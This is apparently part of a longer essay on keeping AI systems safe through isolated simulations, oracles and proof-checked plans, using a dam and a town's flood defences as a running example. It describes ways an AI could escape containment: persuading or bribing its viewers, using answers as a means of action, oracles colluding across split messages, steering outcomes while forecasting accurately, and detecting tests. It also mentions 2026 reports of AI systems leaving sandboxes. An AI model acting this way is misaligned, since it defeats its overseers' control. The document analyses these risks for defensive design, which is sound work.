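Developers have begun to make tests more realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that models can generally recognise most safety evaluations as tests. Their team at OpenAI therefore takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, keeps the opening part of each and has the new model write the next reply. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this as a preview that supplements the company's other checks.

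Replayed conversations still carry traces of the model that took part in them. Li and colleagues examined an earlier version of the technique and found that these traces affected the models' judgements even after the researchers had replaced as many as nine messages at the end of a conversation. The method also needs real conversations to replay. The AI has never run the town's flood defences, so the town has no records of life under it and would have to simulate the whole period, including artificial details.

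### Follow-up questions and repeated runs

Viewers of a finished run can still use the software to look up what happened in a particular street on a particular night, because *z* covers the whole simulated world. They cannot find out what would have happened if the mayor had refused the AI's order, or ask the AI why it closed a road. An interactive simulation, like the video world models that respond to a player's moves, could show the mayor's refusal immediately.

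Cohen and colleagues keep the conversation and isolate the operator instead. The operator can question the AI while the door stays shut. They accept that the AI will try to be convincing, and that it will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell correct answers from merely convincing ones. If a proposal later turns out to be faulty, a better-informed team can go back in and ask the AI for the best argument against its next proposal.

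In Hibbard's system, the viewers would have to order another run, starting from a saved state in which the mayor refuses. This creates a slow exchange in which the AI's behaviour in one run affects what the viewers change, and their changes affect the next run. The philosopher David Chalmers concluded in 2010 that information would inevitably pass both ways between a simulated world and the real one, and repeated viewing is an easy way for that to happen.

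Hibbard finds it hard to see why an AI in one run would want to influence a later one. He worries more about simultaneous runs, because viewers could carry messages between them. His reasoning about successive runs holds if each AI's goal covers only its own run. A goal of preventing floods "in simulations" would cover every run, so the AI in the first run would have a reason to leave instructions that helped the AI in the second. The first condition therefore has to confine the goal to a single run. Hibbard says that these issues are subtle and that he has not completely resolved them.

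Repeated runs can also mislead viewers when no AI is trying to influence anyone. Suppose the engineers revise a harmful AI after each viewing and stop when a run looks harmless. If each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of twenty versions passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64 per cent. The viewers' approval then has the same effect as the reward that could teach a selector to mislead them. The town could limit the problem by fixing the number of runs and the questions in advance, and by keeping records of earlier viewings out of the data the learner uses to build its model.

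Hibbard thinks the greatest risk comes from the viewers. Even without a bribe inside the simulation, intelligent people will see that a powerful AI could serve their private interests if they connected it to the real world. He compares the problem to the control of nuclear weapons, where people may also be the weakest link. His main safeguard is to publish the test results, so that people other than the testers know what the AI can do.

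## The case for AI that models the world and leaves action to people

Hibbard's safeguards work only if the tested AI's goal concerns only what happens inside the simulation, and nobody knows how to ensure that in a trained network. Two research programmes try to avoid this requirement. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, wants to train an AI that makes predictions and has no goals. David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer, would let an AI with unknown goals propose plans, but people would accept a plan only if it came with a proof that it is safe in a model that experts can read.

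Suppose a town lies downstream of a reservoir held by a dam 48 metres high. The operators must decide whether to keep the water at 45 metres or 40 metres through the storm season. The higher level stores more drinking water for the summer, and the lower one leaves more room for a flood.

### Averaging over theories

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called Scientist AI. It consists of a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Hibbard's learner also searches for programs that explain the record, but it keeps only the best one, whereas a Scientist AI would use many theories and give each a weight.

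If *D* is the data, *T* a theory and *F* the event in question, the weights and the forecast are:

*P*(*T* | *D*) is proportional to *P*(*D* | *T*) × *P*(*T*)

*P*(*F* | *D*) = the sum over all *T* of *P*(*F* | *T*) × *P*(*T* | *D*)

Suppose there are two theories about the hills above the reservoir: the ground absorbs rain, or last summer's fires baked it hard and rain runs straight off. Last month a moderate storm sent a surge of water down the river. A surge after a storm of that size is six times as likely if the ground is hard.

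| Theory | Weight before the surge | Chance of such a surge | Weight after the surge | Chance of a flood at 45 m | Chance of a flood at 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbent ground | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Hard ground | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

At 45 metres, the forecast is the weighted average 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.30, or about 13 per cent. At 40 metres, it is about 2 per cent. A learner that kept only the more likely theory would give 2 per cent at 45 metres as well.

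A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 13 per cent chance happen about 13 per cent of the time. Averaging produces calibrated forecasts when the starting weights are right. Among many valleys with the same history, 40 per cent would then have hard ground, and about 13 per cent would flood. With equal starting weights, the forecast would have been 26 per cent. A second surge would bring the two forecasts much closer, to 24 and 29 per cent. More data can therefore make up for poor starting weights, but not for a set of theories that omits the true explanation, such as a landslide into the reservoir.

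No computer could work through every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the average. Bengio and his co-authors argue that their training objective has a single best solution, and that more computing power would bring the network closer to it. They contrast this with current AI systems, which have tended to become more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power.

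### Separating claims from facts

Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, and may come to imitate the writers' aims. Suppose a contractor reports that a dam's spillway, the channel that carries away excess water, is sound. A language model trained on the report learns how contractors write, whether or not the spillway is sound.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose that software rewrite claims in the training data as statements by their sources. A contractor's record that "the spillway is sound" would become "the contractor stated in 2019 that the spillway is sound". Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would enter the data as facts. The trained network, which they call the Predictor, would then have to give a separate probability to "the spillway is sound",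 since the contractor may have said so because it was true or because they wanted to be paid.

This works only if the Predictor learns what the separate statement means. Otherwise "the spillway is sound" might come to mean that an engineer would call it sound. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour the literal meaning, because one fact about the spillway can explain seepage readings, repair bills and complaints. They present this as an assumption and suggest ways to test it, such as checking whether the probability stays the same when someone paraphrases or translates the statement.

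### Training without feedback from the world

The 2026 design forbids any training signal that depends on the effects of the Predictor's answers, to avoid giving it the incentives of a selector that learns from its viewers. If the operators read a forecast, lower the water and avoid a flood, the engineers may not use that outcome to adjust the current Predictor or to choose between saved versions of it. They may use it only as an ordinary record in the data for a later training run.

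Accuracy alone would not rule out steering. Bengio and colleagues describe a number that moves up or down by one at each step, with a chance of rising that depends on the forecast. A forecast of a 70 per cent chance of a rise makes the actual chance 70 per cent, and the same holds for any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent. A Predictor could therefore push the number towards +10 while making only accurate forecasts.

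The paper's remedy is a symmetry called consequence-invariance. If swapping two futures leaves the past and the starting probabilities unchanged, the Predictor must treat both alike. In the example, any upward push when the number is at 5 requires an equal downward push at −5, and there can be no push at 0. The Predictor therefore cannot drive the number to +10 from every starting point. It could still drive the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection this rule gives depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper does not analyse.

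The safety argument ends in a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training error, counted before training has favoured any of them. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

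Those figures are only an illustration, because nobody has measured either quantity. A small *R* is plausible because serious harm would usually require many false safety judgements that fit together. If thirty judgements all had to be wrong, and each had an independent 50 per cent chance of being wrong, only about one Predictor in a billion would get them all wrong. But errors in a neural network often share a cause. For example, a network that confused "sound" with "described as sound" could misjudge every spillway in the country. A small *C* is plausible because training contains no signal about consequences, so it does not directly favour the dangerous Predictors.

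The argument covers hidden goals but not accidental errors. In the dam example, one such error about the hills could be enough to flood the town.

### What the dam's operators would see

The operators ask for the chance of a flood at each water level. A companion network, the Explainer, proposes relevant statements, such as "the ground above the reservoir is hard". The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system averages the results. The operators see a 13 per cent chance at 45 metres and 2 per cent at 40 metres, along with the statements used to calculate them. They then approve a level and set the gates themselves.

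A forecast that the operators read may change what they do. To deal with this, the 2025 paper proposes asking about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no effect on anything else. The forecast of 13 per cent then describes what would happen at 45 metres if nobody saw the forecast, and it remains correct even if it leads the operators to lower the water. This resembles the counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only for predictions in cases where nobody reads its answer. In the 2026 version, the Predictor treats the release of an answer as an action and estimates its effects.

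A second copy of the system can also check whether showing an answer would do harm. For example, Bengio and colleagues say this guardrail would withhold an election forecast that would influence the result. In the later design, the guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold, compared with giving no answer. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

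Suppose that publishing the flood forecast would raise the chance of a deadly panic from 1 to 3 per cent. The log-odds would rise by about 1.1, the same as if the chance went from 0.01 to 0.03 per cent. A single threshold on that rise therefore treats the two cases alike, although the first adds a hundred times as much risk. It still makes sense to compare publishing with silence, because silence can also be dangerous. If the operators would keep the water at 45 metres without the forecast, there is a strong reason for the guardrail to release the forecast.

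### What LawZero has published

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, to develop the Scientist AI. LawZero launched in June 2025 with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio said then that he wanted to demonstrate the method and persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. He thinks a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

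The safety argument of July 2026 is LawZero's most detailed publication on the design. It lists requirements for the software that separates claims from facts but provides no finished algorithm, and it proposes experiments to test its assumptions. The design rules out starting from an existing language model, although Bengio and colleagues say experiments with a converted one could provide useful evidence.

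LawZero's *Research* also describes an experiment on ordinary language models. The team disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it had been processing when the disturbance occurred. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances resembled a technique that developers use only in training, so a model might be able to tell training from use even when the text gives no clue. Hibbard's tests would be less reliable for a model that could do this.

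LawZero (2026) announced on 27 July 2026 that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components of the Scientist AI at scale. The evidence for the Scientist AI is therefore still mostly mathematical.

### A model that experts can read

In 2022, Dalrymple outlined his alternative, the Open Agency Architecture. People and AI systems would build a formal model of the relevant part of the world, and the people affected would negotiate which outcomes they could accept. A powerful AI, isolated from the world, would then propose plans. A separate program would check each plan against the model and the agreed limits, so the AI itself would not need to be trustworthy.

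*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Bengio and others, gives the parts their usual names: the world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the plan meets the specification in the model. Dalrymple pursued the idea as the first director of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million.

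For the dam, engineers and AI assistants would begin by writing down a model. Suppose it contains three assumptions:

- A storm lasts at most five days.
- It brings in enough water to raise the level by at most 4 metres a day.
- The open gates can lower the level by 3 metres a day.

The town, the farmers and the water company would agree on a specification, for instance that water must never flow over the top of the dam. An AI would then propose a rule that the operators hold the water at or below 40 metres and open the gates fully when a storm begins.

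The AI must also supply a certificate, a mathematical object that makes the proof easy to check. Here a simple sum is enough:

*B* = water level in metres + days of storm remaining

On each day of the storm the level rises by at most 4 − 3 = 1 metre and the number of days remaining falls by one, so *B* never increases. It starts at no more than 40 + 5 = 45. The water level can never exceed *B*, so it stays at or below 45 metres, which is 3 metres below the top of the dam. If the reservoir started at 45 metres, *B* would start at 50 and the proof would fail.

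Finding a certificate can be very hard for a real system, but checking one is usually much easier. The plan is for AI to search for certificates and for a small program that people trust to check them. Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, that trust then rests mainly on the specification and the assumptions, so people have to examine those carefully. The dam's operators would sign off on the three assumptions, the agreed limit and the rule, but would not need to follow the proof.

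ARIA's planned uses for its software included AI assistants that help people review sample trajectories, which are individual simulated runs of the model. An operator who watched one might notice that the gates opened without delay every night, although the dam has no night staff. These runs have a more modest purpose than the ones in an ensemble. The proof already covers every run the model allows, so people watch a few to check whether the model itself makes sense.

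Specifications can also use probabilities. Ammann's example is an upper limit on the chance of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. The programme's researchers want to represent uncertainty that nobody can express as a single probability, too. After the fire, for example, hydrologists might agree only that the chance of hard ground lay between 10 and 60 per cent. At 40 metres, the table's figures would then put the chance of a flood between about 0.7 and 3.1 per cent, and a cautious specification would use the upper figure.

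### The programme's change of direction

Safeguarded AI began in 2024 and will run until the end of 2027. ARIA originally planned to develop the mathematical tools, train AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the results on physical systems such as energy grids. It also hoped to build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks the AI's plans.

In late 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to train its own AI systems and moved the £18 million set aside for this work into the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the leading companies' models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities he wanted would probably soon arrive anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that he would reject every team applying for the money.

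It later cancelled the next round of demonstrations on physical systems too, and made cybersecurity the priority. By May 2026 Nora Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser. A second reason for the change, according to Ammann, is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

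The method suits cybersecurity much better than it suits dams or economies, because a program is already a precise text and its model can be almost complete. Ammann cites an earlier American project in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. For climate, epidemics and the economy, she suggests the aim may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent. A ministry could then learn that the parts of its tax model didn't contradict one another, but it would have no guarantee about the tax's effects.

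Some work on physical systems continues. One project applies the approach to the supply of medicines. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes, which gives some idea of how much human effort a readable model requires.

The programme also leaves less to people than the dam example suggests. Ammann wants AI to operate safely in areas that now need human oversight at every step. At the dam, people would approve the rule, and a computer could then open the gates.

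### Whether people can read a learned model

Engineers can inspect the three assumptions behind the dam's proof one at a time, but not the billions of numbers in a trained Predictor. Bengio and his co-authors reply that the Explainer's statements make much of the reasoning visible. The operators can see that the forecast depends on a 40 per cent chance of hard ground, and they can send someone to test the soil. The training objective also penalises inconsistency, such as a direct flood estimate of 5 per cent when the Predictor's own statements imply 13 per cent.

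Even so, the operators would see where the 13 per cent figure came from but not the 40 per cent figure. Researchers call the general problem of getting a model to report everything it has learned "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio and colleagues acknowledge solving it only in part, because a network may hold information that it cannot put into words. They argue that a hidden goal would still have to show up either in the explanations or in a pattern of errors that training discourages. That argument depends on the same unmeasured quantities as their bound.

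### What a readable model leaves out

The explicit model has the opposite weakness. Its proof for the dam is valid, but the model omits the fire. If ground hardened by the fire let in 6 metres of water a day, the level would rise by 3 metres a day, from 40 metres to 55 metres after five days, which is 7 metres above the dam. The Scientist AI gave a 2 per cent chance of a flood from a starting level of 40 metres, almost all of it due to the possibility of hard ground. The explicit model rules out a flood because someone wrote into it that at most 4 metres of water would flow in each day.

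As a partial remedy, Ammann's plans include a monitor that would compare incoming measurements with the model and raise an alarm when they disagreed. A simpler backup system could then take over. If the gauge showed a rise of 3 metres on the first day with the gates open, the operators would know that an assumption had failed. But at that rate the water would reach the top of the dam within three days, so the warning would help only if they had another way to release water or could evacuate the town.

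The two designs could also make up for each other's weaknesses. A learned model could estimate how likely each written assumption is to fail. If the chance of exceeding the assumed 4 metres a day were one in fifty, no proof based on that assumption could support a claim that the dam will fail less than once in 10,000 seasons. The operators would then know which assumption to investigate first.

### From repeated questions to an agent

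A few lines of code could turn a Predictor into an agent, much as the town's forecasting model became one when it was wired to the flood barrier. The code would query the Predictor for the chance of a flood under each of five gate settings, apply the setting with the lowest chance, and repeat this every hour.

Bengio and colleagues accept this. Their design puts anything that acts in separate code, where an inspector can read its goal, and the guardrail checks each action first. A goal written this way is easier to audit than one spread through a neural network, but the design protects nobody if whoever has the Predictor leaves out the guardrail. Their argument does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that others build around the Predictor. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) describes such agentic extensions as a current direction of LawZero's research.

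Repeated questions also make accidental errors more dangerous. Ten successive choices among five gate settings give 9,765,625 possible plans. If the Predictor wrongly rated one plan in 10,000 as safe, about 977 dangerous plans would pass. An operator who considered a single plan would rarely encounter one. A program that searched all the plans for the one that stored the most water would probably find one, because the plans that store the most water also tend to be the most dangerous. The safety argument relies on harmful errors being rare and uncoordinated, but a search like this finds them even if the Predictor has no hidden goal.

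A proof checker offers better protection here, because a plan that is unsafe in the model has no valid proof of safety, however many plans the AI tries. But the search can still favor plans that are risky because of something the model omits. Among the plans with valid proofs, the one that stores the most water has the least margin if the ground turns out to be hard.

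## The case that an isolated simulation still acts through its viewers

Whether the output is a finished run, a forecast from a Predictor or a plan with a certificate, a person looks at it, decides what to do and acts. Sceptics argue that this step undoes much of what isolation achieves, because the simulation still affects the world through that person's actions.

### Why a leakproof simulation would be pointless

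Chalmers made this argument in 2010 about AI systems that run in a virtual world. He described a "leakproof" version of a possible singularity, a rapid rise from human-level AI to superintelligence. Engineers would create the AI inside a simulated environment that nothing could leave and study its behaviour there before deciding whether to give it access to the real world.

He concluded that a truly leakproof arrangement is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI is useful to people only if it affects them, which requires them at least to observe it. Once they do, information has left the simulation and affected them. A simulation that nobody observes leaks nothing, but there is no reason to run it.

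Any simulation, including a weather forecast, can affect the world through the people who view it. A simulation containing an AI is dangerous because its observers could let the AI out, for example by connecting it to the internet. If the AI could talk to them, it might offer to cure diseases or to save people who would otherwise die within days. Chalmers thought that an AI far more intelligent than people could work out which messages would persuade them. Even without a conversation, an AI that had learned human psychology from books could behave in whatever way would lead the observers to release it.

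Designers would therefore have to stop information from getting in as well. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of a talk Chalmers gave the year before, the simulated minds must not be able to tell how people react to them. In his article, Chalmers also ruled out direct communication and any access to information about people. He wanted the simulated world to have as few design quirks as possible, because that world reveals something about whoever built it. He doubted that these measures would contain a superintelligence, but he recommended virtual worlds for early systems because he thought them almost certainly safer than giving an AI a physical body.

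These precautions are poorly suited to simulations meant to guide decisions. Chalmers wanted to test an AI, which can be done in an invented world. A town that wants to know whether its residents will obey an evacuation order needs a model of those residents, based on what they have believed, feared and ignored. An AI inside the simulation could use the same data to work out how to persuade the people watching it. Isolation cannot solve this problem, because the simulation needs the data to be accurate.

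How much this matters depends on what the simulation contains. ECMWF's ensemble affects the people who read it, but no part of it chooses a storm track to influence them. Chalmers's worry about persuasion applies only where the simulated AI, or the program that selects what to display, stands to gain from viewers' reactions. The worry is also weaker when viewers see less. In *The Singularity*, a later reply to commentators, Chalmers writes that the danger of leakage is greatest when someone observes the simulation. He imagines advanced beings who run millions of simulations overnight and gather statistics at the end, and he thinks they may well be able to keep such runs from doing them much harm.

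### Answers as a means of action

Oracles raise the same difficulty without a simulated world. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways to control them and finds considerable challenges. Even a perfectly confined oracle can affect the world through its answers. It might pretend to be benevolent, or bribe or blackmail its controllers. It might also give answers whose practical consequences lead to its release. This could work even on a viewer who would refuse a direct request.

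Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) model this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. The oracle chooses one output from a set *o*<sub>1</sub>, *o*<sub>2</sub>, …, *o<sub>n</sub>*, *e*. By assumption, *e* leads to its escape, and escape earns the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises its reward therefore chooses *e*. The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, so that a design that is safe under them would also be safe with a weaker AI.

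Whether an output like *e* exists for a particular viewer is an empirical question. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal games in which one person played the oracle and tried to talk another into releasing it, and succeeded surprisingly often. These games are poor evidence about trained staff who follow written procedures, although a real superintelligence might be more persuasive than the person playing it. Researchers have since measured AI persuasion in proper experiments, but not with viewers guarding a simulation.

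### Three flows of information

For an engineer, isolating a simulation means controlling three flows:

- from the simulation to outside systems, such as the motor of a flood barrier
- from the world into the simulation, such as live measurements or a record of how viewers react
- from the simulation to the viewer

A read-only simulation has to block the first flow and needs the third. It can restrict the second, though this makes it somewhat less accurate.

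Computer scientists have studied the first flow for more than fifty years. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who lets someone else's program process private data. The confinement problem is how to run that program so that it cannot transmit information to any other program except the one that called it. Lampson found three kinds of channel through which information might leak:

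- **Storage channels** are files or memory that the confined program can write and an outside program can read.
- **Legitimate channels** carry output that the program is supposed to produce, such as a bill for its services.
- **Covert channels** are side effects that nobody intended to carry information, such as how heavily the program loads the computer.

Forbidding the program to call any other program would be enough to confine it, but Lampson judged this quite impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. He proposed instead that any program called by a confined program must be either trusted or confined itself. The customer must also determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels, a rule he called masking. The customer could then calculate the bill in advance from a published price list, so the bill would contain no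 new information.

Lampson thought these rules might be feasible but saw no rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channels seemed to slow the computer down unreasonably.

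In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that AI systems had reached real organisations' computers from test environments that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI described this in its technical report on an intrusion at the software platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic did so in its own disclosure.

Better engineering could prevent such failures, but it would not answer Chalmers. Lampson's definition deliberately leaves open the channel to the caller, and the viewer of a read-only simulation is in the caller's position. Lampson noted that a program might not perform as advertised. He knew of no general technical solution except certifying the program, though the customer would have the incorrect output as evidence. A ministry that changed a tax because of a misleading simulation would have less evidence. It might wait years for the results, and even then it would not know what the old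 tax would have done.

Lampson's rule that a called program must be either confined or trusted also applies to viewers, if we think of the simulation as "calling" a viewer when it displays a result. The sealed room of Cohen and colleagues confines the operator, but only until the session ends. In every other design, viewers can act as soon as they have looked, so the town has to trust their judgement.

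### A definition of isolation

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave isolation an exact definition, which they called non-interference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group sees. To test this, take any sequence of commands *w*, delete every command that came from the first group, *G*, and compare what a member *u* of the second group sees in each case:

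what *u* sees after *w* = what *u* sees after *w* without *G*'s commands

The equation must hold for every possible sequence and every member of the second group. SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, reports that the theory has been quite successful in military systems that separate several levels of secrecy.

Suppose *G* is the town's flood simulation and *u* is the controller of the flood barrier. The simulation does not interfere with the barrier if, for every sequence of commands, the controller receives the same instructions after engineers delete all the simulation's commands. Now let *u* be the viewer. For the equation to hold, the screen would have to look the same whether eight runs in fifty showed a flood or none did. As Chalmers points out, the viewer would learn nothing about the results from such a simulation.

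A designer would therefore require non-interference between the simulation and the barrier, but not between the simulation and the viewer. A correct proof of this could still mislead the town. Suppose the screen turns red and the duty officer orders the barrier closed. The test deletes the simulation's commands but keeps the officer's order, since the officer is a separate user. The barrier closes with or without the simulation's commands, so the simulation passes, even though the officer would never have given the order without the red screen.

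Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge that users may get information in ways their model does not describe. Their method can also include people as components of the system. If the town's engineers modelled the officer as a component that closes the barrier whenever the screen is red, deleting the simulation's commands would change what the barrier does, and the simulation would fail the test. Whether the simulation counts as isolated therefore depends on whether the engineers include the officer in the system.

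### What each safeguard covers

Five common safeguards each deal with part of the problem.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No network connection | Direct effects on outside systems | Whatever viewers do after looking |
| Frozen data snapshot | News and viewers' reactions entering a run | What the snapshot already contains about people |
| Fixed run time | Information in how long a run takes | The results themselves |
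| Separate, trusted display program | The simulation's control over its presentation | Errors in the results it displays |
| Logged queries | Nothing directly, but reviewers can check later | Influence that reviewers fail to recognise |

A frozen snapshot keeps viewers' reactions out of a single run, but not out of later runs. The town would want a new forecast every few hours as the storm approached, and each new snapshot would record what people had done after seeing the last forecast. Using the same snapshot for the whole storm would prevent this, but the forecast would soon be out of date.

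Fixing the run time in advance is an example of masking, because it prevents the program from conveying information through the length of its run. A fixed end also lets viewers wait until the run is complete before looking at it, as Hibbard requires.

The display program restricts what reaches the viewer more than the other four safeguards do. Engineers would write it separately from the simulation and let it accept only certain quantities, such as the depth of water in each street, which it would always draw in the same way. A simulated AI could not show the viewer a billboard, because the program could not draw one. But the program cannot check whether the depths are correct, so even if all five safeguards worked perfectly, the town could evacuate because of a flood that was never going to happen.

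### Thirty-two approved answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose restricting the third flow much more severely. Their low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people have approved in advance. In the most extreme version, it answers one question with yes or no. If the output *e* is not on the list, the oracle cannot give it, however much it would gain from doing so.

An answer chosen from a list of *N* options carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits of information, so a list of 32 allows 5 bits. A minute of video at 5 megabits a second carries 300 million bits, or 60 million times as much.

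| Output | Bits |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 |
| One of 32 approved answers | 5 |
| The number of floods in 50 runs | about 5.7 |
| A page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits each | 24,000 |
| A minute of video at 5 megabits a second | 300,000,000 |

A reviewer could read 32 short answers in a few minutes and consider what a viewer might do after each. Nobody could do this for every possible one-minute video, because the number of such videos is about 90 million digits long.

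The bit count sets an upper limit on how many messages the AI can choose from, and so on how closely it could fit one to a particular viewer. A fixed display program would lower that limit considerably. The count does not measure harm, since one wrong "yes" to a question about launching a missile would do far more damage than an hour of simulated rain, which takes many more bits to show.

The oracle also needs a reason to answer well. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the list names companies and the question is whose shares will perform best over the next week. With 32 companies, the oracle's reward would be:

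*R* = (32 − *r*) / 31

Here *r* is the actual rank of the company the oracle named, so the best performer earns a reward of 1 and the worst earns 0. This works because anyone can check the ranking a week later. It works badly if investors rush to buy the shares the oracle names, since its answer would then affect the ranking. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not people hear it.

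Some answers are hard to score even afterwards. If the oracle recommends one research project out of 32 and a funder pays for it, there is nothing to compare the result with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project chosen at random from the list and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. The funder can judge the results entirely subjectively. This method would be useless for the town, which cannot both evacuate and stay.

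### When safe answers combine

Even if every answer on a list is safe alone, a series of them may not be. Suppose the town asks two questions about traffic and gets the answers "close the north bridge" and "close the south road". Either might be sensible alone, but doing both would cut the town off. Goguen and Meseguer leave a similar problem out of their theory of security, in which someone pieces together secret information from items they are allowed to see.

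Capable oracles might deliberately give answers that are safe separately but dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer, when people are confident only that messages of up to 5 bits are safe. The obvious solution is to ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second for the rest. This does no harm if people can check the first half by itself, because they can then reward and shut down the first oracle before starting the second. But if they can check only the complete answer, both rewards are still undecided when they read it. Each oracle could then contribute half of a dangerous message, and both would gain if reading it led to their release.

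The same can happen with a single oracle that maximizes its total reward over many questions, so its reward must depend only on the current answer. This applies the timing condition from Hibbard's finished runs and the sealed room to each question separately.

The number of possible message sequences grows quickly with each answer. Suppose one message in a million would lead the viewer to do something disastrous. A list of 32 messages chosen at random would have only about a 0.003 per cent chance of including one. But four answers in a row from that list can form 32<sup>4</sup>, or 1,048,576, different sequences. If sequences are disastrous at the same rate, about one of these would be, and an oracle that searched for it could produce it in four answers.

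Anyone exploring a simulation asks many more than four questions, because every street they zoom in on and every branch they follow is another question. Logging the queries would let reviewers examine the whole sequence, but only after the viewer had seen the results.

### What a short answer leaves out

In the storm example, the town would lose little by accepting these limits. Its decision depends only on whether more than five runs in fifty show a flood, and a single bit can convey that.

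The losses are much greater when people do not know in advance what to ask. The viewers of Hibbard's simulation saw that no houses had flooded because the AI had demolished every house near the river. An oracle limited to answers from 0 to 31 would have correctly answered "0" when asked how many houses flooded, and the town might then have connected the AI to its flood defences.

A short list also excludes any option that nobody has thought of, and an answer chosen from it comes without reasons. The dam's operators could send someone to test the soil because the system's output showed that its forecast depended on hard ground. If the output had been only "lower the water," they could have obeyed or refused, but not investigated.

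Restricting the output therefore removes some of the ways an AI can influence viewers and some of the ways they can check it. A town should probably take the short answer when a decision is well understood, repeated and has a known threshold. For an unfamiliar decision it needs a fuller view, and the simulation's safety then depends on why the system produces the scenes it does, which isolation does not control.

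### Advice that everyone can read

Isolating a simulation also doesn't restrict who reads its results. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that gives public advice in a zero-sum contest between a defender and an attacker. The AI can't tell which of them is asking. It has unlimited computing power, while the players do not.

The main theorem is that if the AI fully helps the defender in every such contest, it also gives the attacker what he needs in every one. When the advice lets the defender work out her best strategy, an attacker who computes at least as well as she does can work it out too. He can then calculate his own best strategy from hers by solving a set of linear equations, which is much easier than starting from nothing.

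The theorem applies equally to an oracle in a sealed room and to one on the open internet, and it does not establish whether an AI can escape. Mattsson and colleagues consider isolated oracles in only one paragraph of their discussion, where they doubt that an oracle could be either unique or isolated. If one group can build an oracle, others presumably can too. They also ask why such a capable AI would not act directly or try to change its containment, and they cite Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom for the view that isolating a misaligned oracle gives little assurance of safety. None of these arguments is a proof, and the question about acting directly applies less to a system without goals.

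The theorem's practical lesson for simulated futures is that publishing less of them can help. A map of a coming evacuation shows residents which streets to leave, but it also shows burglars which streets will be empty. In one of the paper's examples, there are four equally likely situations, and knowing the truth helps the defender in two of them and the attacker in the other two. If the AI always reveals the situation, the defender wins half the time on average, no more than without advice. If it reveals only the two that favour her, she wins three-quarters of the time.

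An AI's silence can also reveal information. In another example, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. Without an AI, the attacker does not know which and makes a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a score of 2. An honest AI on her side that can prove she is strong will do so whenever she is, because the attacker then stays away and she scores 3. The attacker learns that silence means she is weak and responds to it with a major attack, which leaves her with a score of −10. With the AI, her average score falls from 2 to −3.5.

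People who know the rule behind Bengio and colleagues' guardrail could likewise learn something whenever the guardrail withholds an answer. In the example, the defender avoids the loss if the AI can commit to staying silent before it learns whether she is strong.

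## Forecasts that change the outcome they describe

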